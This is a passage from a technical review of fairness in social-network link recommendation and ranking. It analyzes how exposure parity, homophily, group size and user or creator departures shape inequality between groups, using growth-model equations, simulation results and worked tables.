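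Some field evidence shows that viewers and recommended members can differ in gender balance. In "People Also Viewed", LinkedIn's list of related profiles, Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues found that the shares of men and women differed by about 9 percentage points among recommended members and by 29 among viewers. LinkedIn did not correct for this because the ranking model used no information about viewers. LinkedIn's predictive parity standard covers only recommended members, and its standard for viewers is a minimum quality of service. A site could meet both standards while one group makes most of the connections.

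### A model of network growth

The simulation is too complex to solve with equations, so Akpinar and colleagues also analyze a simpler model from *Mixed preferential attachment model*, by Avin, Daltrophe and colleagues. Under preferential attachment, people with more links are more likely to attract new ones. "Mixed" refers to the two groups, whose members may prefer to link to their own group.

One person joins at each step and makes one link. The newcomer belongs to the minority with probability $r$. The platform recommends an existing member with probability proportional to that member's number of links. A majority newcomer accepts a majority member with probability $p_0$ and a minority member with probability $1-p_0$. A minority newcomer accepts a minority member with probability $p_1$ and a majority member with probability $1-p_1$. If the newcomer declines, the platform draws again until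 a link forms. Values of $p_0$ and $p_1$ above one half represent homophily.

Let $\alpha$ be the minority's current share of all link ends. Because the platform draws by popularity, each recommendation is a minority member with probability $\alpha$. Repeated draws don't change the relative odds of the two kinds of link, so a minority newcomer ends up with a minority member with probability

$$P_{11} = \frac{\alpha p_1}{\alpha p_1 + (1-\alpha)(1-p_1)},$$

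and a majority newcomer ends up with a minority member with probability

$$P_{01} = \frac{\alpha(1-p_0)}{\alpha(1-p_0) + (1-\alpha)p_0}.$$

Each step adds two link ends. The newcomer's own end belongs to the minority with probability $r$, and the other end belongs to it with probability $rP_{11} + (1-r)P_{01}$. The expected number of new minority ends is therefore

$$E[N] = r + rP_{11} + (1-r)P_{01}.$$

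If the network has $d$ link ends before the step, the minority's expected share afterwards is

$$\alpha + \frac{E[N] - 2\alpha}{d+2}.$$

The share $\alpha$ rises when it is below $E[N]/2$ and falls when it is above, so it settles where $\alpha = E[N]/2$. Without a rule, $P_{11}$ and $P_{01}$ depend on $\alpha$, and this condition becomes a cubic equation. Avin, Daltrophe and colleagues proved in *Assortative Mixing Equilibria in Social Network Games* (2017) that the equation has exactly one solution between 0 and 1, and that the expected share approaches it from any starting network.

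### What exposure parity changes

Under exposure parity, the platform first chooses a group, picking the minority with probability $r$, and then draws a member of that group by popularity. The chance of recommending a minority member is now $r$ instead of $\alpha$. Replacing $\alpha$ with $r$ in the two fractions gives the long-run share directly:

$$\alpha^* = \frac12\left[\,r + r\,\frac{r p_1}{r p_1 + (1-r)(1-p_1)} + (1-r)\,\frac{r(1-p_0)}{r(1-p_0) + (1-r)p_0}\right].$$

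This is Theorem 5.1 of Akpinar and colleagues, with the terms rearranged. The minority's average network size equals the majority's only if $\alpha^* = r$, which is generally false.

With $r = 0.35$ and $p_0 = p_1 = 0.7$, the first fraction is 0.245/0.440, or 0.557, and the second is 0.105/0.560, or 0.1875. The long-run share is then

$$\tfrac12\,(0.35 + 0.35\times 0.557 + 0.65\times 0.1875) = 0.333 .$$

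Without a rule, the cubic equation gives 0.322. Exposure parity removes about 40 percent of the minority's shortfall and leaves the rest.

The shortfall remains because the groups convert exposure into links at different rates. Newcomers prefer their own group, and most belong to the majority. If the platform recommends a minority member to a random newcomer, the newcomer accepts with probability 0.35 × 0.7 + 0.65 × 0.3, or 44 percent. The probability for a majority member is 56 percent. Exposure parity stops popular groups from getting more recommendations, but it doesn't change these rates.

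Within each group, recommendations still go mainly to popular members, which helps early members gain many connections, more in some groups than in others. In the model, someone who joined when the network had $s$ members has roughly $(t/s)^c$ connections when the network has $t$ members. The exponent $c$ is the fraction of the group's link ends that its members gained by being recommended. The table includes a member who joined when the network was a hundredth of its present size.

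| | No rule | Exposure parity | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority's share of link ends | 32.2% | 33.3% | 35% |
| Average connections, minority | 1.84 | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| Average connections, majority | 2.09 | 2.05 | 2.00 |
| Majority's lead | 13% | 8% | none |
| Early member's connections, minority | 8.2 | 8.9 | 10 |
| Early member's connections, majority | 11.0 | 10.6 | 10 |

The gap between the groups' early members is larger than the gap between the groups' averages, and it widens with time. A platform that compares only the averages would overestimate how many minority members reach the top.

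A network may also take a long time to reach these limits. Under exposure parity, the distance from the limit is inversely proportional to the number of links, so half of the starting distance remains when the number of links has doubled, and a tenth remains when it has grown tenfold.

### A rule that reaches equality

Akpinar and colleagues then look for a rule that makes the share settle at $r$. They require every new link to go to a minority member with probability $r$, whatever the newcomer's group. The platform still draws tentative recommendations by popularity, but discards some before the newcomer sees them. Let $q_{ij}$ be the probability that the platform keeps a recommendation of a member of group $j$ to a newcomer from group $i$, where 1 stands for the minority and 0 for the majority.

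For a minority newcomer, the requirement is

$$\frac{\alpha\, q_{11}\, p_1}{\alpha\, q_{11}\, p_1 + (1-\alpha)\, q_{10}\,(1-p_1)} = r .$$

Only the ratio of $q_{11}$ to $q_{10}$ matters here, so the two can be set to add up to 1. Solving for $q_{11}$ gives

$$q_{11} = \frac{r(1-\alpha)(1-p_1)}{r(1-\alpha)(1-p_1) + (1-r)\,\alpha\, p_1}.$$

The same steps for a majority newcomer give

$$q_{00} = \frac{(1-r)\,\alpha\,(1-p_0)}{(1-r)\,\alpha\,(1-p_0) + r(1-\alpha)\,p_0}.$$

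The first result agrees with the formula in the paper, but the second doesn't. The printed formula for $q_{00}$ has $\alpha - r$ in its denominator, so it is undefined at $\alpha = r$, where the system should settle. The cause seems to be a sign error in the proof, which uses $\alpha - 1$ instead of $1-\alpha$ for the majority's share of link ends. The theorem rounds values below 0 up to 0 and values above 1 down to 1. With this rounding, a recommender using the printed formula would show majority newcomers only minority members when $\alpha$ is below $r$, and only majority members when it is above. The minority's share $\alpha$ would still fluctuate around $r$, but these newcomers' lists would switch between all-minority and all-majority.

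With the corrected formula and $\alpha = 0.322$, the platform lets a minority newcomer see 33 percent of minority members and 67 percent of majority members. A majority newcomer can see 73 percent of minority members and 27 percent of majority members. As a result, minority members make up 19 percent of the people a minority newcomer sees and 56 percent of those a majority newcomer sees. Both groups of newcomers see mostly people from the other group, which exactly offsets their preference for their own.

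Akpinar and colleagues conclude that stable equality requires a rule that changes with the state of the network, which seems too strong for their own model. The retention probabilities depend on $\alpha$ only because the platform's first draw does, and the resulting 19 and 56 percent are the same for every $\alpha$. A platform that chose the group first, as it does under exposure parity, could always use those two percentages and get the same result without tracking network sizes.

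The requirement is also stricter than necessary for equality. The minority must receive a share $r$ of all links, but not necessarily of the links from each group of newcomers. With the same numbers, the platform could achieve this by showing everyone 39 percent minority members instead of 35.

| | 39% for everyone | 19% and 56%, by newcomer's group |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations needed per link | 1.96 | 2.30 |
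| Minority newcomers who link to the minority | 60% | 35% |
| Majority newcomers who link to the minority | 22% | 35% |
| Long-run share if $p_0$ and $p_1$ are really 0.8 | 0.346 | 0.337 |

The uniform rule requires almost no extra recommendations per link, compared with 1.95 without any rule, and it is less sensitive to a wrong estimate of homophily. But it leaves the groups largely separate, while Akpinar and colleagues' rule fully integrates them. The uniform rule is probably the better choice if only network size matters. Both rules give the minority more than its population share of exposure, so both would fail an audit for exposure parity.

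Neither rule compensates for past inequality. Each divides new links correctly and lets growth dilute the old ones.

### How far the results carry over

The growth model explains why exposure parity falls short, but it doesn't reproduce the growing gap in the simulation. With $r = 0.35$ and equal homophily in both groups, no value of $p$ gives the majority a long-run lead above 14 percent. A network that started with the simulation's 30 percent lead would therefore become more equal in this model, even without a rule, whereas in the simulation the lead doubled. Akpinar and colleagues point to one difference that may explain this. Acceptance probabilities are fixed in the growth model, but in the simulation they rise with both people's network sizes, and exposure parity doesn't change that.

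The growth model also treats viewers differently from the simulation. Everyone makes one link on arrival and never returns, so $v$ always equals $r$. Equalizing links on the recommended side is therefore enough in the growth model but not in the simulation.

The simulation's result therefore depends heavily on how active well-connected people are, and Akpinar and colleagues say that platforms should check this. They mention that someone with a very large network might stop looking at recommendations and wait for invitations instead. If this were common in the majority, $v$ could reach or exceed $r$, and utility parity could then close or even reverse the gap.

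The outcome also changes under the milder assumption that each group's share of connections made as viewers equals its share of existing link ends. With utility parity on the recommended side, the minority's share of new link ends is then halfway between $\alpha$ and $r$, so $\alpha$ slowly approaches $r$. When the number of links has quadrupled, the majority's lead has fallen from 30 to 14 percent, but the absolute gap has doubled from about 8 connections to 16.

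Several other features of the simulation may matter. Viewers connect with everyone above a probability of one half and nobody below it, which can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in connections. Nobody joins or leaves, and links never lapse. If old links lapsed quickly enough, an early lead could wear off. In the growth model, newcomers arrive without contacts, so they can't meet people through them. *Network Inequality through Preferential Attachment, Triadic Closure, and Homophily* (2025) adds links through mutual contacts to a model of this kind, because researchers still know little about how the three mechanisms interact.

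Observed networks show a similar pattern. In *Homophily and the Glass Ceiling Effect in Social Networks*, Avin, Mathieu and colleagues studied links between students and mentors in computer science, inferred from publication records. Women made up 21 percent of the network and had 1.48 links on average, compared with 1.87 for men. Women and men were also linked to each other less often than expected by chance. This fits the growth model, but the cause is less certain because the share of women had been rising, so women had, on average, had less time to take on students.

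The closest live test was short and covered only the people being recommended. Nandy, DiCiccio and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems*, re-ranked connection recommendations for members of a social network. They were concerned that a model trained on past invitations would keep favoring frequent users over infrequent ones. They adjusted the scores so that, among people whom viewers would invite, both groups had the same score distribution. Invitations to infrequent members rose by 5.7 percent and accepted invitations by 4.9 percent, with no significant change for frequent members.

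This is encouraging because nobody seems to have lost. In the growth model, the number of links is fixed, so one group's gain is the other's loss. But the experiment doesn't show whether the infrequent members became more active viewers afterwards. If they did, a rule on the recommended side could gradually correct the viewers' side too. Otherwise, the larger networks would keep growing faster for the reason the simulation suggests.

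Homophily may be a result of inequality as well as a cause. *Inducing Efficient and Equitable Professional Networks Through Link Recommendations* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2026) models people who have no preference for their own group. They form links to obtain job opportunities, which arrive at random but more often for a privileged group, and they share any they can't use with their contacts. Every link has a cost unless the platform recommends it. Because privileged people have more opportunities to share, they may find it worthwhile to connect only with one another, which raises inequality above its starting level. Recommending links between the groups reduces this inequality. If the starting inequality is large enough, these recommendations also make people better off overall, because fewer opportunities go to people who already have one. In such a network, the acceptance rates $p_0$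 and $p_1$ would change with the platform's recommendations, so a rule based on today's rates would need regular revision.

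## How homophily and group size decide which group gains

In the growth model above, a minority that made up 35 percent of the network ended up with 32 percent of link ends when both groups preferred their own members equally. Other studies of link recommendation find that some minorities gain more than their share. Most of the disagreement disappears when we consider each group's homophily separately and account for what each study counted.

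### Growth without a recommender

*Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks* (Karimi, Génois and colleagues, 2018) studies networks that grow without a recommender. When each newcomer forms one link, the model is mathematically the same as the growth model above, with both groups having the same preference $h$ for their own members. An $h$ of 0.5 is neutral, and lower values mean heterophily, a preference for the other group. The table shows the long-run result for a minority of 20 percent.

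| $h$, both groups | Minority's share of link ends | Average connections, minority | Average connections, majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 41% | 4.08 | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 16% | 1.62 | 2.09 |
| 0.9 | 17% | 1.75 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 20% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Heterophily greatly helps the minority, because four fifths of newcomers belong to the majority and prefer to link to the small minority. Homophily hurts the minority, and Karimi and colleagues find that the harm is greatest when homophily is near 0.8. At that level, majority newcomers rarely choose the minority, while many minority newcomers still choose the majority because it has more members and more popular ones. With complete homophily, the groups form separate networks, so neither loses links to the other.

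As before, the gap is wider among the best-connected members than on average. At $h = 0.8$, the majority's lead in average connections is 29 percent. Among members who joined when the network was a hundredth of its present size, it is about 90 percent (11.1 connections against 5.8). Two studies of the same network can therefore report very different disadvantages if one measures average connections and the other counts how many of the best-connected members come from each group.

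In real networks, the smaller group can be over-represented or under-represented among the best-connected members. *Visibility of minorities in social networks* (Karimi, Génois and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the study, examined contacts between sex workers and their clients, where links mostly cross between the groups. Clients, the smaller group, were over-represented among the best-connected people. In a highly homophilic network of citations between two branches of statistical physics, the smaller branch was strongly under-represented.

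### When the groups differ in homophily

The two groups rarely have exactly the same preferences. Let $o_1 = p_1/(1-p_1)$ be the odds by which minority newcomers favor their own group, and $o_0 = p_0/(1-p_0)$ the odds for majority newcomers. Neutral newcomers have odds of 1, and a preference of 0.8 means odds of 4.

Suppose the minority currently holds exactly its population share $r$ of link ends. It loses a link when a minority newcomer chooses the majority, and gains one when a majority newcomer chooses the minority. The expected loss and gain per newcomer are

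$$\text{loss} = \frac{r(1-r)}{r\,o_1 + 1 - r}, \qquad \text{gain} = \frac{r(1-r)}{r + (1-r)\,o_0}.$$

The gain exceeds the loss if its denominator is smaller, which simplifies to

$$r\,(o_1 - 1) \;>\; (1-r)\,(o_0 - 1).$$

If this inequality holds, the minority's share of links settles above $r$, because the model has only one long-run share. Each side of the inequality is a group's size times its excess preference for itself, so a small group needs a much stronger preference to keep its share of links at $r$. When the majority's preference is 0.7, a minority of 45 percent needs a preference of 0.72, one of 30 percent needs 0.80, and one of 10 percent needs 0.93.

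Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Inequality and inequity in network-based ranking and recommendation algorithms*, found the same pattern with a different measure. They simulated networks with one-way links, like follows, and ranked members by PageRank, which gives a high score to people whom other high-scoring people follow. Minorities were mostly over-represented at the top when the majority was heterophilic and under-represented when it was homophilic. Apart from neutral networks, a minority was fairly represented when both groups were homophilic or both were heterophilic, and the minority was more so than the majority. The inequality gives equality in the same two cases. A group that was under-represented in the top 5 percent usually stayed so until the list covered most of the network.

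A single figure for homophily can hide these effects. In an example from Karimi and colleagues, a minority of 20 percent has a preference of 0.1 and the majority has a preference of 0.7. Assortativity, the usual overall measure, is close to zero for this network, as it would be if both groups were neutral. But under the growth model, the minority would hold only about 12 percent of link ends, compared with 20 percent in the neutral case.

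More homophily within a minority can also reduce its opportunities. *Stronger together?* (2024) finds that this happens when the minority is below a threshold size, however homophilic the majority is. The growth model can't show this effect when only the minority's preference rises, because a newcomer who declines one person draws another. By contrast, people at a social gathering who talk only to their own small group may end up with fewer contacts.

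### The algorithmic glass ceiling

Stoica, Riederer and Chaintreau (2018) added a recommender to a model of a growing social network and proved that the recommender can worsen a minority's disadvantage. The Morning Paper's *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018) describes the model's rules. A newcomer either picks a member at random or copies one of a random member's links, which favors popular people. The newcomer always accepts someone from the same group and accepts someone from the other group with probability $\rho$. When the recommender is active, some newcomers instead get a suggestion from a two-step walk, which starts at a random member and follows two links.

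The minority's share of links settles below its population share even without the recommender, and lower still with it. The number of links per person also follows a different power law in each group, so the minority becomes rarer at each higher level of popularity. The researchers call this widening gap a glass ceiling.

The theorems assume that one group is smaller and that both have the same $\rho$, so the proof covers equally homophilic groups, the case where the inequality above also predicts a loss for the minority. Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021) point out in *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems* that the theorems also depend on one particular recommender and on an existing disparity between the groups.

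In the study's sample of Instagram users from 2014 and 2015, before Instagram suggested accounts, women made up 54 percent of users, but men held most of the top positions (Stoica, 2020). Men also preferred men more strongly than women preferred women. The imbalance was worse when counting simulated recommendations instead of links. When groups are this close in size, a small difference in preference is enough for the minority to gain more than its share. By the inequality, if women had a preference of 0.60 for women, men would do so with any preference for men above about 0.615.

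These recommendations were calculated from a network that had grown without them, so the data show whom a recommender would have favored at first, but not how the network would have changed afterwards.

### Twenty rounds on a Spanish social network

Fabbri and colleagues simulated those later rounds. They started with 500,000 users of Tuenti, once a popular social network in Spain, and split them by age into a majority and a minority of 30 percent. They then relabeled users and rewired links to create four more networks with different group sizes and levels of homophily. In each of 20 rounds, a random fifth of users received three recommendations, all of them friends of friends. Users accepted about one of the three, regardless of group. These accepted recommendations were the only changes to the network's links.

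Their measure of homophily is the share of a group's links that stay inside the group, minus the group's share of the population, so zero is neutral. This measure lets us estimate by hand which group a friend-of-friend recommender will favor. In the first network below, the minority is 10 percent of users and sends half its links to its own members, while the majority is neutral and sends 10 percent of its links to the minority. Following one link from a random user leads to the minority with probability 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 14 percent. Following a second link leads there with probability 0.14 × 0.5 + 0.86 × 0.1, or about 16 percent.

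| Minority's share of users | Homophily, minority | Homophily, majority | Minority's share of recommendations, two-step estimate | Minority's exposure in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 0 | 16% | Above its size and rising |
| 45% | 0.50 | 0 | 79% | Above its size and rising |
| 30% | −0.25 | 0 | 24% | Below its size, falling slightly |
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 37% | Above its size and rising |

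The estimate leaves out popularity and treats all members of a group alike, but its direction is correct in every row. The original network behaved almost exactly like the one in the last row.

The last row is the most surprising, because both groups are homophilic and the minority still gains. Fabbri and colleagues conclude that homophily in both groups doesn't necessarily benefit the majority. This is correct, but their example is close to the boundary. In the two-step estimate, the minority gets more than its population share if

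$$r\,h_m > (1-r)\,h_M,$$

where $h_m$ and $h_M$ are the two groups' homophily on this scale. Here the two sides are 0.18 and 0.14. If the majority's homophily had been 0.26 instead of 0.20, the estimate would have favored the majority. The same comparison correctly predicts the majority's gain in the simulation by Akpinar and colleagues.

The choice of recommender changed the size of the effect more than its direction. With a method based on collaborative filtering, which looks for patterns in who follows whom, a homophilic minority's exposure rose quickly and then leveled off. With SALSA, a random-walk method that Twitter has used, it kept rising for all 20 rounds. Recommending random friends of friends had a much weaker effect, as did a method based on shared contacts. Fabbri and colleagues conclude that homophily determines how fast the imbalance grows and group size determines how large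 it gets, but they reverse these roles when describing the results, so it seems unwise to rely on either claim.

A group's gain didn't reach most of its members. Follower counts became more unequal within both groups in every network. In the first network, where the minority gained, the most popular 1 percent of its members received more than 75 percent of the group's exposure after five rounds.

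### Why another simulation found more losses

Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues (2022) found a less favorable result for minorities in *Link recommendations*. They tested five recommenders on artificial networks of 1,000 people with a minority of 30 percent, covering every combination of preferences from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. In each of 30 rounds, every user followed the top recommendation and dropped a random link. They compared the minority's share of the top 10 percent by PageRank before and after. Four of the five recommenders reduced this share more often than they increased it.

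This count gives equal weight to every combination of preferences, including many that may be rare in practice. Karimi and colleagues note that many social networks are homophilic by gender or ethnicity, so a platform should look at the result for its own combination. Three of the four recommenders follow chains of links. For these three, the typical change was close to zero, and the clearest losses came when both groups were heterophilic.

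Those losses seem to contradict the finding that heterophily helps minorities, but the two-step estimate can explain them. Let $a$ be the share of the minority's links that go to the minority, and $b$ the share of the majority's links that do. If existing links give the minority a share $q$, then friend-of-friend recommendations give it

$$r + (1 + a - b)(q - r).$$

If minority members link to the minority more than majority members do, $a$ is larger than $b$ and recommendations exaggerate the existing imbalance. If both groups prefer each other, $a$ is smaller than $b$ and recommendations reduce the imbalance. Suppose the minority makes up 30 percent of members and receives 10 percent of its own members' links and 60 percent of the majority's. It then holds 45 percent of existing links but gets only 37.5 percent of recommendations, so its share falls as recommended links replace old ones.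 That share is still above the minority's 30 percent of members, but the minority is losing by the measure Ferrara and colleagues use, which compares its share with its own past share.

The formula also fits their other results for these three recommenders. When one group was homophilic and the other heterophilic, almost everyone linked to the same group, so $a$ and $b$ were similar and little changed. When both groups had a preference of 0.8, the minority started below its share and lost more places at the top. With preferences of 0.9 for the minority and 0.7 for the majority, the recommenders could increase the minority's visibility.

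The other two recommenders suggest people similar to the user. The first suggests people who follow the same accounts. In a heterophilic network, such people tend to belong to the user's own group, so this method turned links between groups into links within them and caused the largest changes in both directions. The second, Node2Vec, represents each person as a point and recommends the nearest ones. Its effects were smaller and more balanced, and it was the only recommender that made followers more evenly distributed.

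The simulations also differ in whether group preference keeps affecting new links. In the growth models, each newcomer has their group's preference, so the imbalance never fades. In both recommender simulations, users accept people without regard to group, and homophily affects the results only through the initial links. A live network has both processes, and none of these studies shows which would dominate on a particular platform.

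### Conditions and predicted direction

The table applies to recommenders that follow chains of links. "Much more homophilic" means that the minority's preference is strong enough to satisfy the inequality for its size.

| Minority | Majority | Minority's links, relative to its size | Effect of recommendations | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | In proportion | Little change | Karimi and colleagues; Espín-Noboa and colleagues |
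| Homophilic | Equally homophilic | Below | Falls further | The Morning Paper; Ferrara and colleagues |
| Much more homophilic | Homophilic | Above | Rises further | Fabbri and colleagues; Ferrara and colleagues |
| Homophilic | Neutral | Above | Rises further | Fabbri and colleagues |
| Heterophilic | Neutral | Below | Stays below, small change | Fabbri and colleagues |
| Heterophilic | Homophilic | Far below | Little change | Ferrara and colleagues |
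| Homophilic | Heterophilic | Far above | Little change | Ferrara and colleagues |
| Heterophilic | Equally heterophilic | Above | Falls back toward its size | Karimi and colleagues; Ferrara and colleagues |

Most evidence for the effect of recommendations comes from simulations. The predictions are also less certain for top ranks, which depend on popularity as well as the average flow of links.

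### Real networks over time, and new results on PageRank

*Recommendation Fairness in Social Networks Over Time* (Cao, Helic and colleagues, 2024) followed three real networks: emails at Enron, Norwegian company boards, and co-authors in computer science. Women were the minority in all three, but their share grew over time and homophily declined. When six recommenders were trained on successive snapshots, recommendations became more equal between women and men, mostly because there were more women to recommend. Relative to group size, however, fairness did not improve at Enron or on the boards, and it got slightly worse among the co-authors.

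Cao and colleagues also built artificial networks with groups of equal size and found that extreme homophily or heterophily made recommendations less fair. They measured fairness by calculating the imbalance within each user's list and then averaging over users. If everyone sees only their own group, every list gets the worst possible score, even though both groups receive the same total exposure. The result shows that recommendations can become segregated, which is a different problem from one group getting less exposure. The recommendations also never changed the next snapshot, so the study did not include feedback.

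Theoretical results on PageRank have become more consistent with the simulations. Borgs, Henning and colleagues (2026), in *Power-law hypothesis and (un)fairness of PageRank on undirected multi-type PAMs*, study growth models with two-way links and any finite number of groups. They prove that the share of a group's members above a high PageRank threshold falls as a power law as the threshold rises, with the same exponent as for the number of links. The exponent can differ between groups, and when it does, one group becomes ever rarer toward the top. Earlier work had found the same exponent for every group when links run only from newer to older members. Whether links are one-way or two-way can therefore change how a disadvantage develops at the top.

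Borgs and colleagues conjecture that when two groups have equal preferences, the minority's share of total PageRank is below its population share under homophily and above it under heterophily. They derived an approximation that supports this when PageRank puts little weight on links, and their numerical results also support it, but they haven't proved it.

In *Efficient Edge Rewiring Strategies for Enhancing PageRank Fairness*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) treat a network as unfair to a disadvantaged group if the group's share of PageRank is below its share of the population. Their algorithm finds a central person, removes that person's link to someone far from the group and adds one to someone close to it. It can process a LinkedIn network of more than 3 million people in a few minutes. But it optimizes the group's PageRank only as it stands right after the change, so homophily could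 undo the gain as people form new links.

### One parity target, four different results

A platform that sets exposure parity without measuring homophily doesn't know which of these situations applies. The next table uses the growth model with a minority of 35 percent. The last column gives the share of recommendations that would equalize average network sizes if it were the same for every newcomer.

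| Preference for own group (minority, majority) | Minority's links, no rule | Minority's links, exposure parity | Recommendations needed for equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7 | 32% | 33% | 39% |
| 0.8, 0.5 | 46% | 41% | 24% |
| 0.2, 0.5 | 28% | 31% | 45% |
| 0.3, 0.3 | 42% | 39% | 27% |

Exposure parity moves the result toward equality in all four cases but doesn't reach it in any of them. In the second and fourth cases, it does so by taking recommendations away from the minority. That may be right if the aim is equal network size, but a platform that adopted the rule to support a disadvantaged minority would probably not expect this. A fixed boost is riskier because the 39 percent that produces equality in the first case would leave the minority with 43 percent of links in the second, further above its population share than under exposure parity.

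A platform can measure homophily for this purpose by taking the share of each group's links that stay inside the group, subtracting the group's population share, and multiplying the difference by the population share. If the groups make similar numbers of links per person, friend-of-friend recommendations will favor the group with the larger result. The platform should repeat the calculation as the network changes. The result only partly reflects what people want, because past recommendations helped create the links.

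## When users and creators leave: effects on who is left to rank

In the network models above, people may join but nobody leaves. On real platforms, listeners cancel subscriptions, sellers close their shops and job seekers stop applying. These departures change both who sees the next ranking and which people and items it can include. This is the sampling loop described earlier, and averages per member can hide it.

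### Two groups of almost equal size

De Pasquale and colleagues describe a platform with 1,000 users, 495 in group 1 and 505 in group 2. Group 2 is slightly more interested in the content, so its members receive a recommendation with probability 0.5 in each round, versus 0.4 for group 1. As in the earlier simulation, users who receive nothing leave. Here a newcomer immediately replaces each of them. The probability that a newcomer belongs to group 1 equals that group's current share of users, $x$.

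After one round, the group 1 members who stayed make up $0.4x$ of the population. The share of users who left is $0.6x + 0.5(1-x)$, or $0.5 + 0.1x$, and a fraction $x$ of their replacements belongs to group 1. The new share is therefore

$$x' = 0.4x + x(0.5 + 0.1x) = x - 0.1\,x(1-x).$$

Group 1's share falls by about 2.5 percentage points in the first round. It drops to 26 percent after 10 rounds, 11 percent after 20 and less than 5 percent after 29. With these fixed probabilities, the decline stops only when group 1 has disappeared, although De Pasquale and colleagues describe the population as settling into a biased composition.

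Group 1's share of users falls mostly because of who joins. If newcomers were always split equally between the two groups, group 1's share would settle at 45 percent. If newcomers resembled only the users who had just stayed, its share would fall below 5 percent in 14 rounds instead of 29.

The 0.1 in the equation is the difference between the two service probabilities. If the platform serves both groups equally, the drift is zero for every value of $x$, so the composition stays the same. Group 1 stays at 49.5 percent if equal service begins at the start, but at 26 percent if it begins in the tenth round. An audit of service rates would give the same result in both cases. To restore the balance, the platform would have to favor group 1 for a while. Swapping the two probabilities would restore it in about ten rounds.

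Equal service freezes the composition only on average. With 1,000 users served at about the same overall rate, chance changes the composition by about 14 users in a typical round, and later rounds don't tend to reverse the change. One group would eventually disappear, after well over a thousand rounds on average.

### When the model learns from those who stay

The service probabilities in that example never change. A platform that retrains on its current users will often serve the larger group better, so each departure can make the next one more likely. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, add this effect to the earlier equation for group size:

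$$N_g' = \nu(R_g)\,N_g + b_g,$$

where $N_g$ is the group's size, $b_g$ is its number of newcomers, and $\nu(R_g)$ is the share of its users who stay when their average loss is $R_g$. Loss measures how badly the system serves someone. In each round, the system minimizes average loss over everyone present.

Suppose a service must choose one setting for everybody, such as the balance of a shared front page, on a scale from −1 to 1. One group wants −1 and the other wants 1, and a user's loss is the squared distance between the setting and what they want. If the groups are equal in size, the setting with the lowest average loss is 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1. If the share of users who stay each round is $e^{-\text{loss}}$, both groups keep 37 percent of their members and remain equal in size as long as they gain equal numbers of newcomers.

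This steady state is unstable. When one group gets slightly ahead, the setting that works best on average moves toward that group, so more of its members stay and more of the other group leave. A small lead grows by a factor of $3/e$ each round, or about 10 percent. Eventually the service gives the larger group almost exactly what it wants. Members of the smaller group still arrive, but fewer than 2 percent of them stay for another round.

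Hashimoto and colleagues prove more generally that an equal start is unstable if improving results for one group sufficiently worsens results for the others. The amount needed depends on how strongly users respond to loss by leaving. In one simulation, a classifier was at first about equally accurate for two groups, but after 500 rounds one group had almost no users left.

One remedy, distributionally robust optimization, trains the model for the worst-case reweighting of its data within a set limit. In effect, it ignores losses below a threshold and gives increasing weight to losses above it. The platform doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, but noisy or malicious data can get the extra weight meant for a badly served minority.

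The researchers tested the method on text autocompletion, using tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They asked for 1,000 responses from online workers, who retyped ten tweets with one of ten systems and said whether they would keep using it, then simulated repeated rounds from these answers. Robust training raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70 to 85 percent, while results for the majority dialect were slightly worse. This is weak evidence about whether real users would leave, because the workers only reported what they would do, and the researchers assigned them a dialect instead of recruiting people who speak it.

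Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, add fairness rules to the same equation. They consider a decision-maker who minimizes average error while applying one threshold to everyone, equal selection rates, or equal false positive rates. If people leave because of errors, then under fairly mild conditions a group whose share starts to fall will keep losing share. Requiring equal error rates prevents this, because it equalizes what makes people leave. If the groups' retention rates settle at $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$, their sizes settle at the ratio

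$$\frac{N_A}{N_B} = \frac{b_A}{b_B}\cdot\frac{1-\pi_B}{1-\pi_A}.$$

If groups A and B gain equal numbers of newcomers, retention rates of 90 and 80 percent make group A twice as large as group B. Rates of 98 and 96 percent do the same. A platform that compares retention rates could dismiss the second difference as trivial, even though members of group B leave at twice the rate of members of group A.

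By the same reasoning, exposure parity preserves the mix of providers only if they stay because of exposure and the same amount retains both groups equally well. If creators stay for the income and group B earns less from each appearance, group B will shrink under exposure parity. Equal retention also preserves each group's share of users, but not necessarily the total number. In the example with 90 and 80 percent retention, lowering group A's retention to 80 percent would make the groups equal but eventually leave the platform with a third fewer users.

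### Three creators and a minimum of exposure

De Pasquale and colleagues illustrate the providers' side with an example of three creators and 210 users. The table gives each creator's relevance to each group of users.

| Users | Creator 1 | Creator 2 | Creator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (100 users) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Group 2 (100 users) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Group 3 (10 users) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

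Each user sees one creator per round. A creator who reaches a share $E$ of all users stays with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-100(E - 0.10)}} .$$

On this curve, the chance of staying rises steeply, from less than 1 percent at 5 percent exposure to exactly 50 percent at 10 percent exposure and 95 percent at 13 percent exposure.

If the platform shows every user their favorite creator, creator 2 reaches only the ten users in group 3 (4.8 percent of the audience) and almost certainly leaves. The platform then has to show group 3 creator 1 instead, and the group's utility falls from 0.9 to 0.2 per user.

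The platform could guarantee every creator 10 percent of the audience, or 21 users. To do this with the least loss of utility, it would send creator 2 the ten users in group 3 and eleven users from group 2, and those eleven would lose 0.5 units each. It would also send 21 users from the large groups to creator 3, and they would lose 0.9 units each. In total, users would lose 24.4 of their original 189 units, or 13 percent, and most of that loss would come from the guarantee to creator 3, whom hardly any users want.

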